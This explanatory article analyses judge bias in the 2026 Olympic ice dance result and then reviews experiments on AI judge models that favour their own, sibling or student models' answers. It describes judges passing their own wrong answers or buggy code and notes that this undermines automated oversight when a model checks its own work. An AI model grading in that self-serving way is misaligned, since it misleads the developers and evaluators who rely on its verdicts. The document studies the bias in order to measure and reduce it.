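The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) for the free dance lists judges only by number, but two can be identified from their totals. Judge 1 gave the French 137.45 and the Americans 129.74, putting the French ahead by 7.71 points. The Express Tribune's *Winter Olympics judge faces rigging claims after ice dance gold score dispute* (2026) attributes those totals to the French judge. Judge 5, the American, gave the French 133.57 and the Americans 137.67, putting the Americans ahead by 4.10 points.

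The French judge scored the French couple 2.7 points above her colleagues' average and the Americans 5.2 points below it. The American judge scored the Americans 3.7 points above colleagues' average and the French 1.7 points below. Neither judge's bonus for compatriots was unusual compared with the 4.8-point average in free dances in 2016–17, although the grading scale has changed since then. The French judge's low score for her compatriots' main rivals stands out more, because Heiniger and Mercier rarely found such marking in gymnastics.

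She also put the Canadian bronze medallists about 5 points below the panel's score, but strictness alone doesn't explain her marks, because she put the Lithuanian couple nearly 3 points above it and the second French couple 2 points above it. Sincere taste could still produce this pattern, and one competition is too small a sample to tell. According to Newsday, her marks at the Grand Prix Final two months earlier also raised questions. She had the Americans only narrowly ahead in the free dance, despite two deductions, one for a bad fall.

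### What trimming removed

In the free dance, each judge gave each of the two couples 12 marks, nine for elements and three for components. Only one of the French judge's 24 marks was the panel's sole highest or sole lowest. She gave the Americans 9.50 for presentation, while every other judge gave 9.75 or 10. Trimming removed that mark, so the Americans received 9.82 for presentation, the same as if she had given 9.75.

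Her other marks either fell between the panel's highest and lowest or tied with another judge's. She and one other judge gave the French a 10 for composition. The rule dropped only one of those 10s, so the French averaged 9.79. They would have averaged 9.75 if she had given 9.75. None of the American judge's 24 marks was the sole highest or lowest, so trimming never removed a mark that only she had given.

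When a panel of nine drops its highest and lowest marks, each remaining mark counts for one seventh of the average instead of one ninth. A judge who leans the same way on every item, but never further than the most generous or severe colleague, therefore has more influence on the result.

In this contest the rule happened to help the French. It removed five of their lone low marks and only two of the Americans'. One of the five was a 0 for the couple's twizzles, a series of fast travelling turns that the other judges marked between 2 and 4. With plain averages, the French would have won the free dance by 0.71 points instead of 0.97.

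The next table shows what happens to the final result if some marks are left out and the rest are trimmed again in the usual way.

| Marks left out | Final result |
|---|---|
| None | France by 1.43 |
| French judge, free dance only | France by about 0.4 |
| French judge, both dances | United States by about 0.5 |
| American judge, free dance only | France by about 2.25 |
| Both judges, free dance only | France by about 1.2 |

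The Associated Press's statement that the Americans would have won without the French judge is right only if her marks are removed from both dances. In the rhythm dance, she scored the French nearly 6 points higher than the Americans. Removing her marks from the free dance alone would have given the Americans that dance by less than a tenth of a point, too little to overcome the French lead from the rhythm dance.

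These calculations don't show who deserved to win. Removing the judge most favourable to one side helps the other side, whether or not that judge was biased. The five-to-four majority for the Americans in the free dance is no more reliable, because one of the five judges preferred them by only about 0.02 points.

### Keeping judges away from compatriots

If judges recuse themselves from scoring compatriots, nobody has to decide afterwards whose marks to discard. Neither skating nor freeski requires this. Krumer and colleagues note that freeski rules require every judge on a panel to come from a different country, so each athlete has at most one compatriot judge. This limit helps trimming, which works poorly when two judges on a panel are allied.

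The obvious recusal rule would keep judges on the panel but exclude their marks for compatriots. In Zitzewitz's samples, this would have removed only 6 to 7% of all marks. But in the 2026 free dance, it would have increased the final French margin to about 1.6 points. The rule would have removed the French judge's modest bonus for the French and the American judge's larger bonus for the Americans, while keeping the French judge's low marks for the Americans.

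A recusal rule therefore also has to stop judges from scoring their compatriots' close rivals, which in practice means using neutral judges for the whole contest. Gymnastics usually does this in its single-apparatus finals, but it is much harder in a large field. Before the 2002 reforms, more than half of all skaters had a compatriot on the panel. Enlarging the panels, which was meant to dilute bias, raised the proportion to 69%.

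Leaving out the marks of a judge from the athlete's own country also doesn't reduce favours from the other judges. Removing that judge from the panel altogether should reduce them, but a rule applied to one panel at a time can't prevent exchanges of favours between disciplines.

### The skating union's response

The ISU expressed confidence in the ice dance scores and said that it uses several mechanisms to reduce the effect of differences between judges. That is true, but trimming, the main mechanism for combining marks, removed only one of the French judge's 24 marks for the two leading couples. More than 10,000 people signed a petition for an investigation, and Newsday noted that the Americans had little recourse unless the ISU chose to open one.

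The ISU then changed how it supervises judges, appointing its first Heads of Officials in July 2026. Emilie Billow is responsible for figure skating and Nathalie Lambert for speed skating. Their job includes training and evaluating officials and managing their performance. Billow, a former member of the ISU's technical committee for singles and pairs, discussed education, accountability and the role of technology in an interview with Kellar (2026), *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency*.

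Skaters may also be allowed to contest judges' marks. Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026) reported in October that the ISU would discuss the change, citing Leena Laaksonen, who chairs the singles and pairs committee. An appeal would be easiest to win against a single mark that is plainly wrong. The French judge's free dance marks would be hard to challenge individually, because nearly all of them matched a colleague's or lay within the panel's range.

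## Controlled experiments on how far judge models favour themselves and their relatives

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) suspected early on that judge models favour their own answers, and called this self-enhancement bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* points out that early studies like theirs covered only a few pairings of judge and candidate, mostly on open-ended tasks with no objective way to tell which answer was better. Later experiments collected far more verdicts and controlled for answer quality.

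### Eight models grade one another's medical answers

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues, led from Stanford University, used eight 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. It included simulated consultations and two side tests as well as the 620 clinical questions, for a total of 13,760 judgments.

Its main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is a same-item comparison based on ranks. If *r*(*k*, *j*) is the rank that judge *k* gives model *j*'s answer, with 1 the best of eight, the bias of judge *j* on that question is:

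$$D_j=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj}-r_{jj}$$

Suppose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes an answer that the other seven judges rank 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 4th, 5th and 6th, an average of 4. If Sol ranks its own answer 2nd, the bias is 4 − 2 = +2. If Sol ranks it 6th, the bias is 4 − 6 = −2.

All eight judges favoured themselves, ranking their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Part of this gap arises because the other seven judges also raised their own answers, which pushed the rest down. If every judge raises its own answer by *u* positions, it lowers each rival answer by an average of *u*/7, and the measured gap is *u* + *u*/7. A gap of 1.22 therefore corresponds to a lift of about 1.07 positions.

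| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias | Extra points it gave itself (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
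| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The first two columns follow from the published win rates. For example, Sol ranked its own answer above 89.5% of its seven rivals' answers, so on average it placed 0.7 answers above its own, giving its answer an average rank of 1.7.

The two OpenAI judges had by far the largest bias. Sol placed its own answers close to the top, while the other seven judges placed them in the middle of the field. A medical benchmark with Sol as its only judge would therefore rank Sol much higher than one with any of the others.

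Claude Opus 5's bias score of 0.97 is hard to interpret. The other judges gave its answers an average rank of 2.0, so the score could not have been much higher than 1. A biased judge would score this close to the limit, but so would a fair judge that was better than the others at recognising the best answer.

The Qwen figures are weak evidence for a different reason. A judge that ranked at random would give every answer an average rank of 4.5, which is better than the worst answers deserve. The other judges gave Qwen 3.5 122B's answers an average rank of 6.6, and Qwen gave them 5.9. That is about a third of the way to 4.5, and ordinary mistakes could account for it. Mistakes can't explain the results for Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 5, because the other judges ranked those models' answers close to 4.5.

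Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of its rivals' answers. Terra may be strict with everyone, and comparing raw scores doesn't account for that. Ranks avoid the problem because a strict judge still has to put the answers in order.

### Changing the instructions, the names and the task

The five grading criteria might have rewarded a style that some models share with the prompt. To check, the researchers had the judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. The average bias was 1.26, almost the same as before. Judges still picked the same best answer 87% of the time, but they put all eight answers in the same order only 16% of the time.

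Showing the models' names made little difference either. On 200 questions, the judges' average bias towards their own answers was 1.24 positions without names and 1.15 with them. The fall is statistically significant for the panel as a whole, but among individual judges it is significant only for Opus.

The medical specialty did not seem to matter either. The bias ranged from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, but randomly shuffling the specialty labels often produced differences just as large.

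Longer answers generally ranked higher, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. But the judges showed less self-preference on answers that were longer than usual for the model that wrote them, so a shared preference for longer answers doesn't explain the main result.

For the consultations, Ansari and colleagues took 200 teaching cases and had each of the eight models play the doctor. Mistral Small 3.1, a model from a fifth developer, always played the patient. Doctor and patient each spoke four times. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns, and the average bias was +0.57, +0.53, +0.62 and +0.61 positions, respectively. The small differences between lengths could be due to chance.

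This is about half the bias in single answers, possibly because the patient's lines, which the same model wrote in every conversation, dilute each doctor's style. Sol's bias fell to between 0.73 and 1.20 positions, and the bias of both Claude judges was close to zero after two turns.

The consultations also show that a judge's win rate for its own work can be a misleading measure of bias. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first of the eight after two turns and last after eight turns, and the share of rivals it placed below itself fell from 73% to 30%. It still favoured its own work at the end, when its Answer Rank Bias was +0.41, down from +0.62.

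Each model wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked each set once, so the study doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs. More importantly, physicians had not finished their blind review of the answers, so the study can't rule out that Sol detected clinical strengths in its own answers that seven other judges missed.

### When one answer is correct

Researchers can separate this kind of insight from favouritism by using tasks with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven open-weight 2024 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families acted as judges, comparing their own answers with those of seven rivals that ranged from a very small Llama to GPT-4o. Every judge faced the same rivals, because a judge's answers would deserve to win more often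 against weaker ones.

The researchers calculated two percentages from the informative cases, those in which exactly one of the two answers is correct. The legitimate share is how often the judge was right when it chose its own answer. The harmful rate is how often it chose its own answer when that answer was wrong. The table compares a large judge with a small one.

| Judge and task | Legitimate share | Harmful rate |
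|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 97% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, facts | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 85% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 52% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts | 33% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 53% | 44% |

The larger model's two percentages are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 such cases and wrong in the other 5. If the judge chooses its own answer in 93 of the 95 and 4 of the 5, then 93 of its 97 votes for itself are legitimate (96%), but its harmful rate is 4 out of 5 (80%).

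Most of a strong model's self-preference is therefore justified, and across the eleven judges, those that were better at a task judged it more accurately. But the stronger models were also more likely to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong. This is a problem for automated oversight if a developer uses a strong model to check its own work, because the check is meant to catch those errors.

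The 86% figure is less reliable than it seems because it is a simple average over seven rivals. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A strong model seldom loses to weak rivals, so those 100% rates are probably based on very few questions. The harmful rate also lacks the baseline that Roytburg and colleagues later proposed, so part of it may be due to poor judging rather than self-preference.

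The judges in these tests had to give a verdict immediately. Letting them reason first reduced the harmful rate. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out a short chain of reasoning, its rate fell from 71% to 56% in mathematics and from 50% to 30% in code. A related model trained in long reasoning had rates of 35% and 5%. On factual questions, short reasoning cut the rate from 76% to 57%, but the long-reasoning model's rate was barely lower, at 56%, perhaps because a model can't reason its way to a fact it doesn't know. The long-reasoning figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, since they come from a different model judging its own, different answers.

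### Yes-or-no criteria

Another way to limit a judge's discretion is to replace the overall verdict with a list of yes-or-no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this removes self-preference. They used twelve models as both candidates and judges, and began with criteria that a program can check. Some were simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, and others were tests that code either passes or fails.

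The measure uses only criteria that an answer failed, and counts how often the judge marked them as met. It then divides the judge's error rate for its own answers by its error rate for answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models has a ratio of 1.

On the coding tests, eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although it was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio this large can come from few errors. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own has a ratio of 20.

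A good programmer's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge and made comparisons only within each group. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so subtle mistakes explain only part of the effect. But the ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 6.0 to 1.1 for the hardest code, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias.

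Self-preference was weaker on the simple instructions. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two significantly. More reasoning did not reduce self-preference there, unlike in the mathematics and coding tests above. Yes-or-no criteria produced about as much self-preference as numerical scores and much less than direct comparisons between two answers, but they don't make a judge safe to use on its own answers.

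The researchers also used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 criteria written by people, many of them matters of opinion such as tone. No program can check these, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models as the reference. After an adjustment for its general leniency, GPT-5's score for itself was 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the score based on the majority vote. Most other judges scored GPT-5 below the majority vote, and GPT-5's score for itself was about 9 points above the average of the other eleven judges. Some of those judges were small models that may have undervalued good answers, so the true figure is uncertain. Either gap could change the ranking of closely matched models.

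Self-preference was stronger on criteria that deduct points for faults. It was also stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy.

### Judges that mark their own work down

Some judge models are harder on themselves than on others, much as a few Dutch gymnastics judges were harder on their compatriots. Yang and colleagues found this in 9 of the 20 judges they tested, without using any human labels. They paired each judge's own answers with about equally good ones, using scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.

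LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, did so in 74.1% of pairs. To measure how often it would stick to a given answer that wasn't its own, the researchers showed it equally good answers by two other models, with one designated in advance as the target. LongCat chose the target both times in 43.4% of pairs. Its self-preference is the difference, 30.7 percentage points. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points.

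The second figure also measures how consistent a judge is. Either answer is equally likely to be the target, so a perfectly consistent judge would score about 50%. LongCat's 43.4% means that it gave the same verdict in both orders about 87% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 10.8%, so its choice depended on the order in almost four fifths of pairs. Its self-preference of −10.2 points is therefore weak evidence that it undervalues its own answers.

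The researchers also tested whether each judge could recognise the better of two answers at least 2.5 points apart. Seven of the 20 judges were right less than 80% of the time, and Kimi K2 Thinking, at 51%, was close to guessing. Of the 13 that reached 80%, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four marked themselves down by more than 8 points, and three (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear) were close to neutral. A developer who wants a fair judge therefore can't just choose the most capable one.

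GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro determined which answers counted as "equally good". Three human experts classified a difficult selection of the answers and agreed with the two models on 79.8% of pairs. If the models overrate Claude's style, Claude's harsh grading of its own answers may be partly correct.

Yang and colleagues also reduced self-preference by changing the prompt. They had the judge pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. In four strongly biased judges, this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Much of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three improved by less than 20% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Most of the tasks were open-ended and,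 unlike mathematics problems, had no single correct answer that reasoning could reach.

The same judge can also be biased in one field and not in another, so an organiser who has tested a judge on code can't assume that the result holds for medicine. In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 1.71 on code but 0.90 on HealthBench, so it was slightly harder on its own medical answers than on those of unrelated models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 1.34 on code and 0.71 on HealthBench. Maverick was one of the five models that set the standard for HealthBench, which probably hides some of its bias. Haiku was not one of the five, but a larger Claude model was.

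### Siblings, successors and models of the same type

Evidence about favouritism between related models is more mixed. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues found that judges from the same developer as the model that wrote an answer ranked it 1.27 positions higher than judges from other developers did. They caution that the same-developer judges include the model that wrote the answer, so this difference can't show whether the developer's other model also favours it.

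Their averages suggest that judges also favour their siblings' answers. Half of the same-family rankings come from the model that wrote the answer and half from its sibling, so if models didn't favour their siblings, the family figure would be only about 0.6. The actual figures, 1.27 for families and 1.22 for judges' own answers, imply that the model that wrote an answer ranked it about 1.4 positions higher than other developers' judges did, and that its sibling ranked it about 1.2 positions higher. By this estimate, having a model's sibling judge its answers instead would leave most of the bias in place.

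HealthBench gives less support for family preference. Pombal and colleagues note that judges from Google's Gemma family overrated the smallest Gemma model. The two larger Gemma judges scored it 3.1 and 4.4 points above the standard, but four of the five unrelated Llama and Qwen judges overrated it by a similar amount, between 3.2 and 4.9 points. The largest Qwen judge and the GPT and Claude judges scored it below the standard. GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, both from OpenAI, each scored the other slightly below the standard.

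In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. All twelve then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores. The researchers averaged each judge's scores for each model's captions, then adjusted for how generous the judge was and how good the captions were. A self-preference score of 1 means that a judge rated its own captions one standard deviation above the twelve judges' average for those captions.

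All twelve scores were positive, with and without the reference captions. Without self-preference, about half would be negative. InternVL2.5-8B scored 3.02, close to the highest value possible with twelve judges, so almost no other judge rated its captions as highly. GPT-4o scored only 0.55 when it had the reference captions. These scores don't measure a model's bias in points, because a small difference in points produces a high score when the other judges agree closely.

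One caption shows what the bias can look like. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges gave this caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it the maximum of 1.0, above its average of 0.76 for its own captions.

LLaVA-1.5 showed the clearest family effect, rating two of its successors 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations above average. Both successors inherited parts of its design or training data. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen also tended to favour each other, with positive scores in 9 of 12 pairings, though chance alone could produce a result almost that lopsided. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other despite coming from different developers. Overlapping training data might explain this, but outsiders can't check whether the data overlaps.

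Models can be related even more loosely, by generating text in the same way. Most language models write one word or word fragment after another, while diffusion language models work on a whole block of text at once. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had three models of each type answer 150 prompts and score all the answers from 1 to 10. They adapted Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, replacing human scores with the average score from the other five judges.

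Five of the six judges gave their own answers extra points, and the bonus across the whole panel was 0.38 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's bonus was close to zero, possibly because the prompts mixed several fields. However, two judges scored other models of their own type lower than the other judges' scores would predict. DiffusionGemma, one of the diffusion judges, scored other diffusion models 0.46 points lower, and Haiku scored other non-diffusion models 0.21 points lower.

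Casu and colleagues found no general tendency for models to mark down their own type. The average effect across the panel was −0.07 points, which was not statistically significant. The ordinary Gemma 4 model from which DiffusionGemma was converted showed no clear preference for or against its own type, so a shared origin evidently doesn't guarantee shared biases. DiffusionGemma was harsh towards similar models but gave its own answers 0.54 extra points.

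### Model-written and human-written text

All these experiments compare models with other models, so they can't detect a preference for model-written text in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues reported in *AI-AI Bias* (PNAS, 2025) that large language models favour communications written by large language models.

Judge models may also favour AI-written clinical answers over human ones, according to a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and others that Ansari and colleagues describe. The preference depended more on the length and language of an answer than on whether the judge could tell who had written it, so hiding the author's name would do little to reduce it.

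If every judge model on a panel is biased against a physician's answer, comparing the judges can't reveal the bias, and dropping the highest and lowest scores can't remove it. Barring each judge from grading its own developer's models doesn't help either. Sport would have the same problem if all the judges and all but one of the athletes came from the same country.

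## Experiments on why the bias arises and whether hiding the author helps

A judge model may favour its own answers because it recognises them, because their wording is familiar, or both. Shared training data could make other models' answers familiar too, which might explain why judges also favour related models. Hiding the author may reduce the bias if the judge needs to know who wrote an answer, but can't do much if the judge prefers a certain kind of text.

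### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model. They asked the model which summary it had written and, in a separate prompt, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without special training. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, but after training on summaries of 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time.

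Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. To check whether extra training alone caused this, the researchers also trained models on unrelated properties of the summaries, such as their length or number of vowels. Those models fell on the same line, so training seems to have raised self-preference only where it also raised recognition.

The training may simply have taught the model a habit of picking its own summary, though. Both questions asked for a choice between the same kind of pair of summaries, so a model that has learned to pick its own when asked which one it wrote may also pick it when asked which one is better. The unrelated training can't rule this out, because it would not have taught that habit.

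*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by testing trained judges on a different task, ranking many models' answers to the AlpacaEval questions. After the most effective recognition training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after most kinds of training. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

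The judge's preference shifted to whichever text it had been trained to identify as its own, which is good evidence that recognition can cause self-preference. But the effect was weaker and less consistent when the training task was less like judging, so a habit of picking certain text could still explain part of it.

It is less clear how well models recognise their own writing without such training. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 1,000 texts and asked which of the ten had written each one. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. On texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, the ten models averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on long ones, below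 the 90% they could have scored by always answering no.

St. Amand and colleagues attribute such disagreements largely to the form of the test. Models generally did better when they could compare two texts side by side, as in the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, than when they saw one text alone. They also tended to identify whichever text seemed better as their own. Their accuracy was close to perfect against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. This tendency doesn't fully explain the results, because most of the models still appeared to beat chance against models of equal strength.

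Models tend to claim good text as their own, which makes any correlation between recognition and preference hard to interpret. If a model claims an answer because it thinks the answer is good, the preference causes the claim. In coding tests by Pombal and colleagues, the self-preference ratio among nine open-weight judges was 1.88 for code that the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for code that it didn't. But overlooking a bug in its own program could lead a judge both to pass the program and to claim it.

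### Familiar wording

The usual measure of how predictable a text is to a language model is perplexity. If the model gave the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

$$\mathrm{Perplexity}=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose an answer has three words, and the judge gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the judge was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. If it had given each word a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges had a perplexity of about 2 for their own family's answers and about 4 for other answers, and adjusting for this difference reduced the family preference by 61%.

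The case for familiarity began with Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared answers from two models, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs. Their bias score compares how often the judge agrees with people who preferred its own answer and how often it agrees with people who preferred the rival's:

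$$\mathrm{Bias}=P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{own answer won})-P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{rival's answer won})$$

GPT-4 had the highest bias score, 0.520. It agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 human verdicts in its favour (94.5%) but with only 118 of the 278 against it (42.5%). A judge that chose at random would score zero. GPT-4's score probably overstates its favouritism, because it won 88% of these comparisons and its losses may often have been narrow or due to one person's unusual taste. A fair judge would also disagree with people more often in such cases.

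To find out what the judges were responding to, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model) between the two answers. Most judges preferred the more predictable answer, and several did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. The researchers concluded that judges prefer predictable text regardless of who wrote it, and favour their own because it is usually the most predictable.

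The researchers couldn't test the familiarity explanation on GPT-4, the most biased judge, because OpenAI didn't make its word probabilities available. The explanation also doesn't fit one of the judges they could test, oasst-pythia-12b. That model favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than others were. It should therefore have favoured its own answers, but it slightly underrated them.

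Later work also suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges comparing answers in different languages, and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Squared, these correlations mean that perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. One judge tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

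Pombal and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge. In that quarter, the self-preference ratio on the coding tests was still 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). The judges' own programs may still have been somewhat more predictable than the others, but familiarity would have to have a very strong effect for the remaining difference to produce that ratio.

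### Students of the judge

Preference leakage extends the problem to models trained on a judge's outputs. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered 30,000 questions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each small model on each teacher's answers. They chose small models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to avoid habits picked up from other teachers. The students then answered questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers compared their answers in pairs.

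If *W*(*i*, *j*) is the share of comparisons that teacher *i*'s student wins when teacher *j* judges, the leakage score for two teachers is:

$$L(i,j)=\frac12\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right],\qquad A(i,j)=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's 62% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 38% of the time when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate under its own teacher is 12/50 = 24% above its average. Gemini's student gets the same 24% advantage from its own teacher, so the leakage score is 24%.

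Li and colleagues found about the same for this pair of teachers, with a score of 23.6% when the students were copies of Mistral 7B and 27.9% when they were copies of Qwen 2.5 14B. When the teachers were Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% for the Mistral students and 21.9% for the Qwen students, but when they were GPT-4o and Llama, both scores were close to zero.

The score can't show that both judges are biased, because one partial judge and one neutral judge can also produce a positive score. One student's win is the other's loss, so both halves of the formula are positive whenever one judge gives its own student more wins than the other judge gives that student. All the large scores involve Gemini, which may be unusually partial to its own student. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither strongly favours its own student over the other's.

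The researchers then compared three ties between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: identity, family and inheritance. In the inheritance test, a student that had learned from the judge wrote the training data for a new student. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
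| An earlier student of the judge, answering the questions it had trained on | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering different questions | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

The inheritance results are striking because the preference was almost as strong with a model that had never been trained on the judge's own answers. The low score for distantly related models is weaker evidence that distance reduces favouritism. GPT-3.5 Turbo and its counterpart, Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older models, and if they judged less consistently, their verdicts would have been closer to chance, which would also have lowered the score.

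Leakage rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no safe threshold. It also depended on how the student learned. The score was 5.2% when the student trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of existing answers, and −2.7% when the student only saw a few of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt.

Judges don't seem to need to recognise their students' answers to favour them. They identified those answers only 30% to 53% of the time, but BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained for the purpose, could tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy. So the answers contained clear signs of which teacher the student had learned from, even though the judges could not reliably identify them. This fits familiarity better than recognition as an explanation, although Li and colleagues did not measure how predictable the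 judges found the answers.

When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the rewrites lowered the score less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%.

### True and false labels

Chae and colleagues removed the models' own writing from the test. Each of their ten models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The elements were ready-made sentences describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. A simple classifier still correctly identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

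All ten models first scored all 300 selections, without labels, on a seven-point scale. The researchers then adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. Judges gave their own selections just 0.003 extra points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

That figure leaves out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave most selections one of two neighbouring scores. With them, the estimate is a statistically significant 0.181. There is a good case for leaving them out, because poor judging can look like self-preference. A second analysis kept all ten judges but allowed each to have a different bias, and found no significant self-preference on average.

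Chae and colleagues regard this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But every model chose from the same sentences. This removed most of the differences in predictability that Wataoka and colleagues measured, and most of the clues by which a judge could recognise its own work. The lack of self-preference is therefore compatible with both explanations.

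For the second part, the researchers assembled 40 pairs per judge, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost identically. The judge then scored every selection six more times, three times labelled as its own and three times labelled as another model's. The table shows the average scores.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
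|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

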